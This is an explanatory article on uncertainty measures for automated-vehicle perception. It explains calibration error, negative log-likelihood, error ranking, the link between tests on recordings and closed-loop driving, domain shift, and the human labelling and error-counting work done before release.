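# Online and offline uncertainty measures in perception systems, and where people are needed

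## Uncertainty in perception, and what online and offline mean

A perception system is the sensors and software that an automated vehicle uses to detect, classify and locate the objects around it. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Software, mostly deep neural networks, turns the data into a list of objects and their positions. This list may omit a pedestrian, or include one where there is only a signpost, without looking unusual. Engineers therefore compute uncertainty measures, which are numbers that indicate how much to trust an output. Some can be computed while the vehicle is driving, in time for it to slow down or stop. Others need labelled data, long computation or a person's judgement, and developers use them when working on the system.

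Perception is one part of an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for these terms, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions the makers designed the system for, such as roads, weather and time of day. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Under SAE's definition, the vehicle can stop at the roadside or in its current path.

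The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has nearly the same definitions, and the Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change them. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

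### From a camera image to a score

When a front camera captures an image, software first resizes it to the format the network accepts, which is 640 by 640 pixels for YOLOv8s, the detector in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026). The network then runs once on the image (one forward pass) and produces many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and a score for every class of object. The software discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several overlap heavily. The result might be a single box around a person at the kerb, with the class "pedestrian" and a score of 0.95.

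The threshold removes weak detections along with their scores. In a vehicle with a normal setting, the rest of the system therefore receives no box for a faint pedestrian, and no low score to show that the detection was doubtful. The 2026 study set the threshold at 0.001, far below a normal operating value, to keep the weak detections it examined.

Detectors differ in how they compute the score. A common method is softmax, which converts the network's raw activation *a* for each class into a number between 0 and 1:

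$$v_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

Suppose the activations are 5 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 0 for car. Softmax converts these to scores of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) describes the simplest uncertainty estimate as 1 minus the highest score, which here is about 0.05.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) rejects reading 0.95 as a 95 per cent chance of being right, because softmax assumes a closed world with a fixed list of classes. The scores always add up to 1, even for an object that belongs to no class on the list. The formula also depends only on the differences between activations. Subtracting 10 from all three activations in the example would make the evidence for every class weak, but the score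 would still be 0.95.

Training also pushes the scores up. The label for each training example gives the correct class a probability of one and every other class zero, and training moves the network's scores towards those extremes. Aravantinos and Schlicht give this as the reason networks tend to be overconfident. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove right, is typically poor until engineers correct it, and Abrecht and colleagues add that it gets worse on inputs unlike the training data.

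*Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes a detector that works on point clouds, the sets of 3D points that a lidar produces. Most of its pedestrian predictions with a score above 0.8 were wrong. Poles and signs look much like people when each is only a column of points. The detector learned partly from unlabelled data, so this result does not carry over to detectors in general, but it shows that a high score alone is not enough to trust a prediction.

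The box can be wrong too. A common test counts a detection as correct if its box and the labelled box overlap by more than half of the total area they cover. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts false detections into boxes of the wrong scale, boxes slightly out of place, and "ghost detections" with no pedestrian near them. It argues that a false box among a real crowd disrupts driving less than a random one on an empty road. A single confidence score does not distinguish these cases.

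### Three kinds of uncertainty

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) traces such errors to three kinds of gaps in what a model represents.

**Aleatoric uncertainty** (also called "aleatory") comes from randomness or noise. For example, a pedestrian far down the road at dusk covers a few dozen pixels, and sensor noise changes those pixels from one image to the next. More training images would not restore the missing detail, though a better camera might.

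**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from limits in what the model has learned. For example, a network may be uncertain about wheelchair users because they are rarer in traffic than people on foot, and therefore rarer in its training recordings. More examples of them would help reduce this uncertainty.

**Ontological uncertainty** is ignorance of something relevant that the model does not represent at all. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which the designers of many datasets had not foreseen. A detector would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) defines a pedestrian as a person in the road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, so this classification is an error. The error matters because a scooter moves much faster than a person walks.

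The boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty are blurred. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, points out that weather counts as aleatoric when it simply varies, and as epistemic when engineers have modelled it badly or tested too little in it. An uncertainty can also change from one kind to another over time. A missing "scooter rider" class is an ontological problem, but once a developer has added the class and has only forty pictures of scooter riders, the problem is epistemic.

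Gansch and Adee give an example with made-up probabilities. A camera system has only two classes, car and pedestrian. The analysts assume that 60 per cent of the objects it encounters will be cars, 30 per cent pedestrians and 10 per cent something unknown. This distribution represents aleatory uncertainty, and the entry for unknown objects represents ontological uncertainty. For a real pedestrian, they assign a probability of 0.9 to the output "pedestrian", 0.005 to "car" and 0.045 to no detection. They assign the remaining 0.05 to "car/pedestrian", which the classifier can never output. This 0.05 represents epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects the analysts' own doubt about how well the classifier performs.

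The chance that the system fails to detect an unknown object is 0.7. Weighting the miss rates by how common each kind of object is, we find that the system misses about 11 per cent of all objects. Unknown objects make up nearly two thirds of these misses, although they are only a tenth of the objects on the road. The system gives no score for any object it misses. The 11 per cent and two-thirds figures are approximate because the printed probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

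### Four ways to handle it

Gansch and Adee also sort what engineers can do about uncertainty. The timing in the table follows from their examples.

| Way | Examples | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A simpler architecture; a narrower ODD | Before release |
| Removal | Safety analysis during design; field observation and updates later | Before release and in use |
| Tolerance | Sensors with overlapping views; networks that output their own uncertainty | Engineers build it in before release; it works in use |
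| Forecasting | An estimate of the uncertainty that remains, as a basis for the release decision | Before release |

They would try prevention first, because it makes further steps unnecessary. For example, a company that keeps its vehicles off streets with scooters doesn't have to handle scooters unless someone rides one onto a street the vehicles use. But public roads are too varied for prevention and removal to suffice, so the vehicle also needs some tolerance of the uncertainty that remains.

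Tolerance does little against ontological uncertainty because engineers can build in only what they know at design time. For this kind of uncertainty, Gansch and Adee prefer removal in use, which means watching the fleet and extending the model when something new turns up. Forecasts need the same field data. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for systems that can be hazardous even when no part is broken, requires field monitoring to check whether the estimate of remaining risk was correct.

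### Safety measures and safety mechanisms

Safety engineers have an older distinction that divides methods differently from this one. In Aravantinos and Schlicht's terms, a safety *measure* applies at design time and aims to reduce or eliminate failures before deployment, for example through thorough test coverage or a redundant design. ("Measure" here means an action, not a quantity as in "uncertainty measure".) A safety *mechanism* applies at runtime. It detects a failure and reacts to prevent the dangerous consequence, but does not change the failure rate.

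To build a mechanism, engineers list the faults that could cause the failure, then design a way to detect each fault and a reaction to it. The faults must be specific, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car" rather than "bad classification". Uncertainty estimation is part of detection. Because a fault is either present or absent, Aravantinos and Schlicht conclude that the continuous uncertainty value has no safety role of its own and only helps decide whether a fault is present.

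Aravantinos and Schlicht answer an objection to using runtime mechanisms for neural networks by arguing that these networks behave partly like hardware. The objection is that runtime mechanisms were developed for hardware, which fails at random, whereas software returns the same output given the same input and internal state, so engineers should find and fix the bug when it fails. But shifting a pedestrian slightly in an image may change a network's result, and engineers cannot predict which shifts will do so. Abrecht and colleagues describe the same brittleness in video, where an object may appear in some frames and vanish in others although the scene has hardly changed.

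The analogy works for that kind of flicker but less well for the scooter, which a detector may misclassify in every frame. Redundancy lowers failure rates only if the parts fail independently, and a network that processes images from two cameras will probably output "pedestrian" for both.

### Online and offline

A hypothetical vehicle has a pedestrian detector fed by six cameras, each taking 10 images a second. Together they produce 60 images a second, or 216,000 an hour. Each camera delivers a new image every 100 milliseconds, and in that time a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. A processor handling the images one at a time would have less than 17 milliseconds for each.

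An uncertainty measure is online if its result is available while the system operates, early enough to change what the vehicle does on the current drive. It is offline if engineers compute it on recorded or test data during development, before release or between updates. Abrecht and colleagues make the same distinction between field operation and development. They say that which one suits a method depends on how much computing it needs and whether people have to analyse the result.

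The same number can be online or offline, depending on whether it is available in time to affect the drive. The detector's score for a box is online when the planning software receives it in time to brake. If an engineer runs the detector over last month's recordings, an identical image gets the same score, but that score is offline. A value computed on the vehicle is also offline if it is only stored for upload that night, because by then it can't affect the drive it came from.

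How soon a result is needed depends on the action. The European Commission's 2022 regulation gives a time scale of milliseconds for steering and emergency braking, and seconds for lane choice and overtaking; the 2026 amendment describes these functions without the time scales. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so a result that takes that long is too late for an emergency stop but may still be useful for deciding whether to overtake.

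Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty. Three concern the developers' own work and are naturally assessed offline: how clearly they defined "pedestrian", how well their data cover the ODD, and how much the people who label the images disagree. Czarnecki and Salay want the other four assessed in operation as well as in development: the difficulty of the scene (distance, occlusion, poor light), the properties of the sensors, the model's own uncertainty, and the match between the road and the training data.

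"Online" and "offline" have another meaning in the literature on testing. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) defines offline testing as running a network by itself on a fixed dataset, and online testing as placing it in a closed loop, where its outputs steer a vehicle and so determine the next image. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the words the same way when it asks whether results on recordings can predict how well a model will drive.

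Ul Haq and colleagues found that many safety violations in closed-loop testing did not show up on the datasets, while large errors on the datasets always led to severe violations in the loop. In their case study, then, a bad result on recordings reliably indicated a problem, but a good result was only weak evidence of safety. "Testing on recordings" and "closed-loop testing" are safer names than "offline testing" and "online testing", because "offline" and "online" can also describe the measure, and either kind of measure can be tested either way. For example, an engineer who replays recorded drives through an alarm meant for the vehicle is testing an online measure offline.

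### Where people come in

A person who spent five seconds on each image would need 300 hours to look through what the six cameras record in one hour. Nobody can check the detector's output image by image during a drive, so human work is concentrated at three other points.

Analysts work during development, when they have days or weeks available. They define the classes, label images, look for the causes of errors and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. All of these tasks depend on material that does not change during the work.

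The helper acts during a drive, on the rare occasions when the vehicle requests help. The helper may be a driver on board or a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. The helper has seconds or minutes to judge one situation, usually without the labels and tools that an analyst has.

The investigator works after the drive, looking for the cause of a crash, a strange stop or a run of odd scores. EU law calls the supply of evidence "in-service monitoring", which covers data from the manufacturer and other sources on how safely the system performs in the field. An investigator cannot change the drive, but may be the first person to notice that someone labelled a pedestrian in the recording was riding a scooter at 20 kilometres an hour.

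## Measuring uncertainty against labelled data during development

A vehicle on the road has no labels, so its software cannot compute how often detections with a confidence of 0.95 are correct. Developers can compute this on recordings, but people must first label them, which is slow. Developers then run the detector on the recorded images and compare the class and position of each predicted box with the labels. This produces a list of detections, each with a confidence and marked as right or wrong. The measures below summarise that list in different ways, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another.

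### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Engineers sort the detections into bins of similar confidence, usually 10 to 20 of them. In each bin *b* they compare the average confidence with the share of detections that are right, and they weight the gap by the bin's share of all *N* detections:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

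Suppose a detector produces 1,000 detections. Of these, 800 have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 90 per cent of the time, and 200 have a confidence of 0.60 and are right 45 per cent of the time. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.07$$

On average, the confidence differs from the accuracy by 7 percentage points. Here it is always too high, but ECE would be the same if it were always too low by the same amounts. The average also doesn't show that the gap in the worse bin is 15 percentage points. This largest gap is the maximum calibration error, which Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, considers perhaps the most suitable metric for safety-critical uses, although it is unstable on small test sets.

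Averaging within a bin can also hide errors. The 800 confident detections might be 640 cars, right 95 per cent of the time, and 160 pedestrians, right 70 per cent of the time. A confidence of 95 per cent is then exact for cars and 25 points too high for pedestrians, but the bin as a whole is right 90 per cent of the time and looks only slightly overconfident. Computing ECE separately for each class would reveal the difference.

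Scores can also have a low ECE without being useful. In the example, 810 of the 1,000 detections are correct. If the software replaced every score with 0.81, ECE would be zero, but the scores would no longer help anyone tell a correct detection from an incorrect one.

### What calibration leaves out

The most serious gap in ECE is that it leaves out pedestrians the system never detected. In the example, ECE is 0.07 whether the detector found all of 810 labelled objects or only half of 1,620, because a missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence to put in a bin. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) points out that two variants of ECE designed for detectors also leave out missed objects.

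Developers therefore have to count misses separately. Under UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, manufacturers should support the claim that perception performs acceptably with at least the rate of missed objects and the rate of false detections. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), the voting version of the standard left manufacturers to decide how to run the tests.

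ECE also depends on the confidence threshold. If an engineer lowers the threshold, 9,000 more boxes might appear with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1 per cent are right. ECE would then fall from 0.07 to 0.007, although the original 1,000 detections would be as overconfident as before. Lane describes this effect as a drawback of ECE for detectors, whose low-confidence boxes cluster near zero. It is hard to compare ECE between two detectors unless the engineers chose the thresholds in the same way.

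### Negative log-likelihood

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises each detection according to how little probability the detector gave to what turned out to be true. With *c* for the confidence, and *y* equal to 1 for a right detection and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\right]$$

A correct detection with a confidence of 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the sum, while a wrong one at 0.95 adds 3.0 and a wrong one at 0.999 adds 6.9. The average for the 1,000 detections above is 0.42.

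Engineers could now correct the scores by changing 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.45. ECE would drop to zero on these recordings, but NLL would drop only to 0.40, because the scores, though now calibrated, still don't separate right detections from wrong ones very well. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, call NLL a hybrid, since it measures both performance and the quality of the uncertainty estimate. An engineer can't tell from a change in NLL alone which of the two has changed.

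NLL can be computed for each detection, unlike ECE, which needs a set of them. An engineer can therefore sort the recordings by NLL and look at the worst cases first. But NLL penalises confident errors heavily, so it is sensitive to bad labels. If someone forgot to label a pedestrian, a correct detection with a confidence of 0.999 counts as a confident error.

### Ranking errors and rejecting detections

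Many uses of uncertainty need only the order of the scores. If wrong detections reliably have lower confidence than correct ones, a threshold can separate them even when the scores don't match how often detections are correct.

The ROC curve shows how well confidence separates right detections from wrong ones. For every confidence threshold, it plots the share of wrong detections that fall below the threshold (errors caught) against the share of right detections that do (false alarms). The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen right detection has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

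The example has 810 right and 190 wrong detections, which make 153,900 pairs of one right and one wrong detection. The right detection has the higher confidence in 79,200 pairs, and 67,500 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, the area is 0.73. Correcting the scores as above would keep their order, so the area would not change. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise this measure for ignoring how good the underlying classifier is. For example, a detector with 19 errors in 1,000 detections can have the same area as one with 190.

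The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted detections (risk) against the share of detections that the system accepts (coverage) as the threshold changes. If the system accepts everything, coverage is 100 per cent and risk is 19 per cent. If it rejects the 200 detections at 0.60, coverage falls to 80 per cent and risk to 10 per cent.

The table compares the original scores, the corrected scores and a constant score of 0.81.

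| Measure | Original | Corrected | All 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| NLL | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 10% | 10% | 19% (random choice) |

Researchers often compare methods over all thresholds using the area under the risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues show that this area gives too much weight to errors with high confidence. They prefer to divide the accepted errors by all cases, including rejected ones, which gives 8 per cent in the example instead of 10. This changed the ranking of methods on five of their six data sets.

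Both versions come from classification, where a rejected case usually goes to a person, such as a doctor. A vehicle that rejects an uncertain detection has nobody to pass it to. In the example, 90 of the 200 rejected detections are real objects, but their loss appears on the curve only as lower coverage. For driving, the curve is therefore useful only with a count of the real objects that each threshold removes.

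### Do good scores on recordings predict good driving?

All of these measures treat each detection separately, but the effect of an error on the road depends on what the vehicle does next. Researchers have studied this link mainly with networks that turn camera images directly into steering or a planned path. In these studies, the label is an expert driver's action, and the error is the difference between the network's output and that action. The results apply only indirectly to pedestrian detectors.

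Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often tests on recordings disagree with closed-loop tests. They ran three steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios each. A network passed the test on recorded image sequences from the same simulator if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. It passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two limits correspond because a car that holds a course 2.5 degrees off for 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour ends up about a metre to the side.

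The results disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 per cent of scenarios for the three networks. Across all three, the cars went too far from the lane centre in a total of 224 of the 270 runs, and the networks had passed on the recordings in 150 of those. Only two runs passed after the network had failed on the recordings, and both were close to the limits. In one scenario the steering error was below one degree in every image, but the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre because the errors accumulated, which can happen only in a closed loop.

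Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, in which testing on recordings would be enough. No rule they found was more than 71 per cent accurate at predicting when tests on recordings would agree with closed-loop tests. Their networks date from a 2016 competition and failed most closed-loop runs, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The accumulation of small errors is a more general problem.

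*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2025, tries to make recordings more predictive by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. Its reasoning is that recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving, so a plain average buries the few difficult moments. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network several times on each recorded input with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.
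2. Compute the variance *u* of the predicted actions.
3. Multiply the error on that input by *u* raised to a power γ, which sets how strongly uncertainty counts.
4. Average over the data set, and combine several kinds of error with tuned weights β.

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(a_i,\hat a_i)$$

Here *a* is the expert's action, *â* is the model's, and *L* is an error such as the absolute or squared difference. With γ = 1, suppose the error is 0.02 and the variance 0.01 on an empty road, while the error is 0.10 and the variance 0.20 at a pedestrian crossing. The error at the crossing is five times as large as on the empty road, but the weighted error is a hundred times as large.

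The study tested this uncertainty-weighted error on 82 models in the CARLA driving simulator. The models were all variants of a design called TransFuser, but differed in image network, amount of training, dropout rate and whether they used lidar. Each model drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The driving score was the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

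The uncertainty-weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with about 0.61 for the best of the earlier measures in the study. A measure that counts only large steering errors reached 0.22, and one that counts errors relative to the size of the correct action reached 0.56. Replacing dropout with an ensemble (several separately trained networks) as the source of the variance raised the uncertainty-weighted error's correlation to 0.80, though dropout still takes less computation for large models. Based on the squared correlations, the uncertainty-weighted error accounts for about 48 per cent of the variation in driving scores with dropout and 64 per cent with the ensemble.

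In another test, a single model supplied the uncertainty weights for all 82 models. The correlation was 0.67 when that model was briefly trained and 0.73 when it was fully trained. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from picking out difficult images, and less from each model's uncertainty about its own output.

The study also included tests with small robot vehicles. Indoors, where the vehicles encountered traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing their path, the weighted error correlated best with every driving measure. On longer outdoor routes with pedestrians, it best predicted whether the vehicle finished, but the unweighted error better predicted the driving score. Tests with full-sized vehicles remain to be done.

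The 0.69 and 0.80 come from 82 models of one family, and the study optimised the weights β, so part of the gain may not carry over to other designs. The formula also gives almost no weight to an error when all the runs agree on a wrong action, because the variance is then close to zero. A model that confidently treats a scooter rider as a pedestrian could produce this kind of error.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results across different designs. Distance from the expert's path predicted closed-loop driving poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven methods (−1 would be ideal). A composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark did much better, at 0.90 over eight methods. NAVSIM follows the planned path for four seconds through recorded traffic and scores collisions, staying on the road and progress. With so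 few methods, a rough 95 per cent interval for the 0.90 is about 0.5 to 0.98. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* found the NAVSIM score less predictive than its own measure in CARLA, so the 0.90 may not hold elsewhere.

The definition of good driving also affects these correlations. SafeDrive had the best collision score on recordings but ranked third of the eight methods on NAVSIM and fifth in the closed loop, partly because the simulator penalises slow driving. A developer who cares mostly about collisions should check the collision count separately from the driving score. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

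### When the conditions change

A detector's calibration depends on the images used to measure it. When calibration gets worse on unfamiliar images, the scores can be too high or too low depending on the object's class and size, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors on such images. The usual corrections don't solve this. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the network's activations by a single number before softmax. Engineers choose that number using labelled data, and it is right only for similar images.

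Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain and snow, and at night. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night, although DETR was already a weak detector in clear weather.

YOLOv8m's ECE improved from 0.020 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, but the share of labelled pedestrians it found fell from 54 to 32 per cent. It missed about 566 of the 829 people in the night images. The pedestrian detections it did make were correct slightly more often than in daylight. An engineer who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the detector worked well at night.

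The clear images and the bad-weather images came from different data sets, so the weather was not the only change. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) make a cleaner comparison for darkness because their day and night images come from the same data set. They used clear daytime images to set a fixed detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of objects on average. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night.

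Their method chooses the highest threshold that keeps the average miss rate on *n* labelled images, plus a small safety margin, within the limit α:

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 labelled images and a limit of 20 per cent, the measured miss rate R̂ must be no higher than about 19.2 per cent. The guarantee holds only if the new images could have come from the same pool as the labelled ones, so it does not cover night images if the labelled ones were all taken by day.

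Setting a separate threshold for night brought the misses back within the limit but led to 43 to 117 false detections per image. It also requires the vehicle to detect which conditions it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

A new city or camera can cause the same problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor faults, weather and lighting among the changes that degrade a network's output, along with changes in the objects themselves, such as winter clothes on pedestrians when the training images came from summer. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Oksuz and others trained a detector on one driving data set and tested it on another, recorded in different places with different cameras. At its chosen threshold, the detector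 missed 58 per cent of objects, while only 13 per cent of its detections were false.

Engineers can use labels from the new conditions to correct the scores, but this does not recover objects the detector misses. In another experiment that Taylor and colleagues cite, recalibration on street scenes with artificial fog cut a calibration error that includes box position from 18.5 to 10.0 per cent, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

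## Doing the human analysis before release

Measures computed on recordings depend on labels and on rules for comparing them with the detector's output. People define the labels and write the rules, although software now does much of the routine labelling.

### Deciding which errors are dangerous

An average error rate gives every error the same weight. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road surface is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, but a standard training objective doesn't account for the difference. They describe risk as exposure (how often something happens) multiplied by severity.

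Engineers can estimate from recordings how often a detector makes each error, but someone has to choose how severe each error is, and that choice can change which error carries more risk. Suppose a detector mistakes a bus for a truck 1,000 times in a million kilometres, and a person for road once. If the bus error has a severity of 1 and the person error a severity of 10,000, the person error carries ten times the risk of the bus error. If the person error has a severity of 500 instead, it carries half the risk of the bus error.

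Safety engineers make this choice in a hazard analysis, which examines what the vehicle might do in each driving situation if perception were wrong. Czarnecki and Salay want the analysis to produce requirements for perception that specify which facts the system must establish, at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty. A large pothole affects safety, for example, unlike slight roughness in the road, which affects only comfort.

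### Counting errors

In a simple error count, a true positive (TP) is a detection that matches a labelled object, a false positive (FP) is a detection with no match, and a false negative (FN) is a labelled object with no match. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices behind such a count. A test oracle is the procedure that decides whether an output is right. The table applies two sets of rules to the same detector output. Its cases are adapted from Hoss, with invented lengths and a scooter rider as the misclassified object.

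| Case | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds only the last 4 metres of a 12-metre truck | Box centres must be within 2 metres: one false negative, one false positive | Rear ends must be within 2 metres: one true positive |
| One box covers two cyclists | A box can match one object: one true positive, one false negative | A box can match several objects: no false negative |
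| The detector classifies a scooter rider as a pedestrian | Classes must agree: one false negative, one false positive | Classes may differ: one true positive with the wrong class |
| A truck hides a cyclist | The cyclist counts: one false negative | The test excludes hidden objects |

The strict rules give four false negatives and two false positives, and the lenient rules give none of either. Both sets of rules are defensible. For the hidden cyclist, one engineer could argue that the system should have tracked the cyclist from before the truck blocked the view. Another could answer that the planning software should assume someone is behind the truck anyway.

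Hoss describes the rules of the tracking challenge for nuScenes, a public driving data set. Box centres must be within 2 metres of each other, and the classes must agree. The test ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on their class. A vehicle takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, but 1.4 seconds at 130 kilometres an hour. A range limit that is reasonable in a city could therefore exclude dangerous errors on a motorway.

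Hoss concludes that nobody can define error counts objectively. Developers can publish their matching and timing rules exactly, but the labels still depend partly on subjective judgement. Hoss therefore accepts error counts as safety evidence only if developers have defined them clearly. Even a perfect count isn't enough, because a detection may match a pedestrian but give the wrong speed.

### Writing the labelling rules

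Labelling rules tell annotators which objects to label, which class to choose and where to draw the box. These rules are hard to write. For example, under Czarnecki and Salay's definition, someone pushing a scooter is a pedestrian and someone riding it is not, but the rules must also cover a person standing on a scooter at a red light.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. One recalled uncertainty about whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant enough to label. Another had used a list of classes from the United States that didn't include trams. A third objected to 140-page guidelines. Rules that cover more cases are harder to remember and apply.

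The right labeling rule depends on what the labels are for. One expert warned against drawing boxes too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. Others reported that annotators often don't know the purpose of their work, because instructions pass through several companies before reaching them. The interviews identify 18 types of annotation error but do not measure how common each one is.

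### Labelling and resolving disagreements

The hypothetical vehicle with six cameras records 216,000 images an hour. If labelling takes one minute per image, an hour of driving requires 3,600 person-hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Each week, a team of 20 people each working 40 hours would label about 13 minutes of driving.

Annotation time depends on how many objects an image contains, so an estimate of one minute per image is too high for an empty road and too low for a crowded one. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured 44 seconds per box when annotators drew boxes around people in KITTI, a widely used set of street images. At that speed, an image with five pedestrians takes 3 minutes 40 seconds, and an hour of such images recorded at 60 per second takes 13,200 person-hours.

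Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so developers can leave most of them unlabelled. The nuScenes challenge evaluates two moments per second. At that rate, each hour of driving by the hypothetical vehicle would still produce 43,200 images to label, which would take 720 person-hours. People can therefore label only a selection of what a fleet records.

Careful labelling also requires several people to look at the same object, because a single annotator's answer can't show disagreement. In the KITTI experiment, 11 people judged whether each box contained a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing. Multiplying the two shares gives a soft label, a probability that the person is a pedestrian. If all 11 see a human but only 4 of 11 see someone standing or walking, the soft label is 0.36.

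Considerable doubt remained after 11 people answered the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", with a 95 per cent confidence interval that was 0.41 wide on average. The most careful version used about 48 answers per box, which narrowed the interval to 0.24 but added 125 seconds to the drawing time. The quicker versions introduced more label errors than they corrected.

Some disagreement remains even when nobody has made a mistake. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) had three annotators list the acceptable driving responses in 1,768 scenes. Their lists were identical in 78.5 per cent of the scenes, and the other 380 scenes needed a further decision. Even one extra response on a list counted as disagreement. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where more than one cautious response can be reasonable. For *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a data set built on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, annotators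 flagged ambiguous cases and experts made the final decision.

### How many labels are wrong

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public data sets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Expert reviewers found that the original labels omitted 41.5 per cent of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1 per cent in Cityscapes, both sets of street images. The KITTI figure includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the original team had deliberately left unlabelled.

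Most of the omitted objects were small or hard to identify. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall with a soft label of at least 0.8, the missing labels come to 2.4 per cent of the original number in KITTI and 3.6 per cent in Cityscapes. KITTI's pedestrian labels are worse. For people at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions, the 2025 experiment found that at least 18 per cent of labels were missing or badly placed.

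New labels can change the ranking of detectors. On KITTI, YOLOv8-L's average precision (a score out of 100 for finding objects without false detections) fell from 74.7 with the original labels to 26.7 with the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. Part of this change comes from different rules about which objects count, not from labeling mistakes. On the other data sets, the ranking stayed largely the same.

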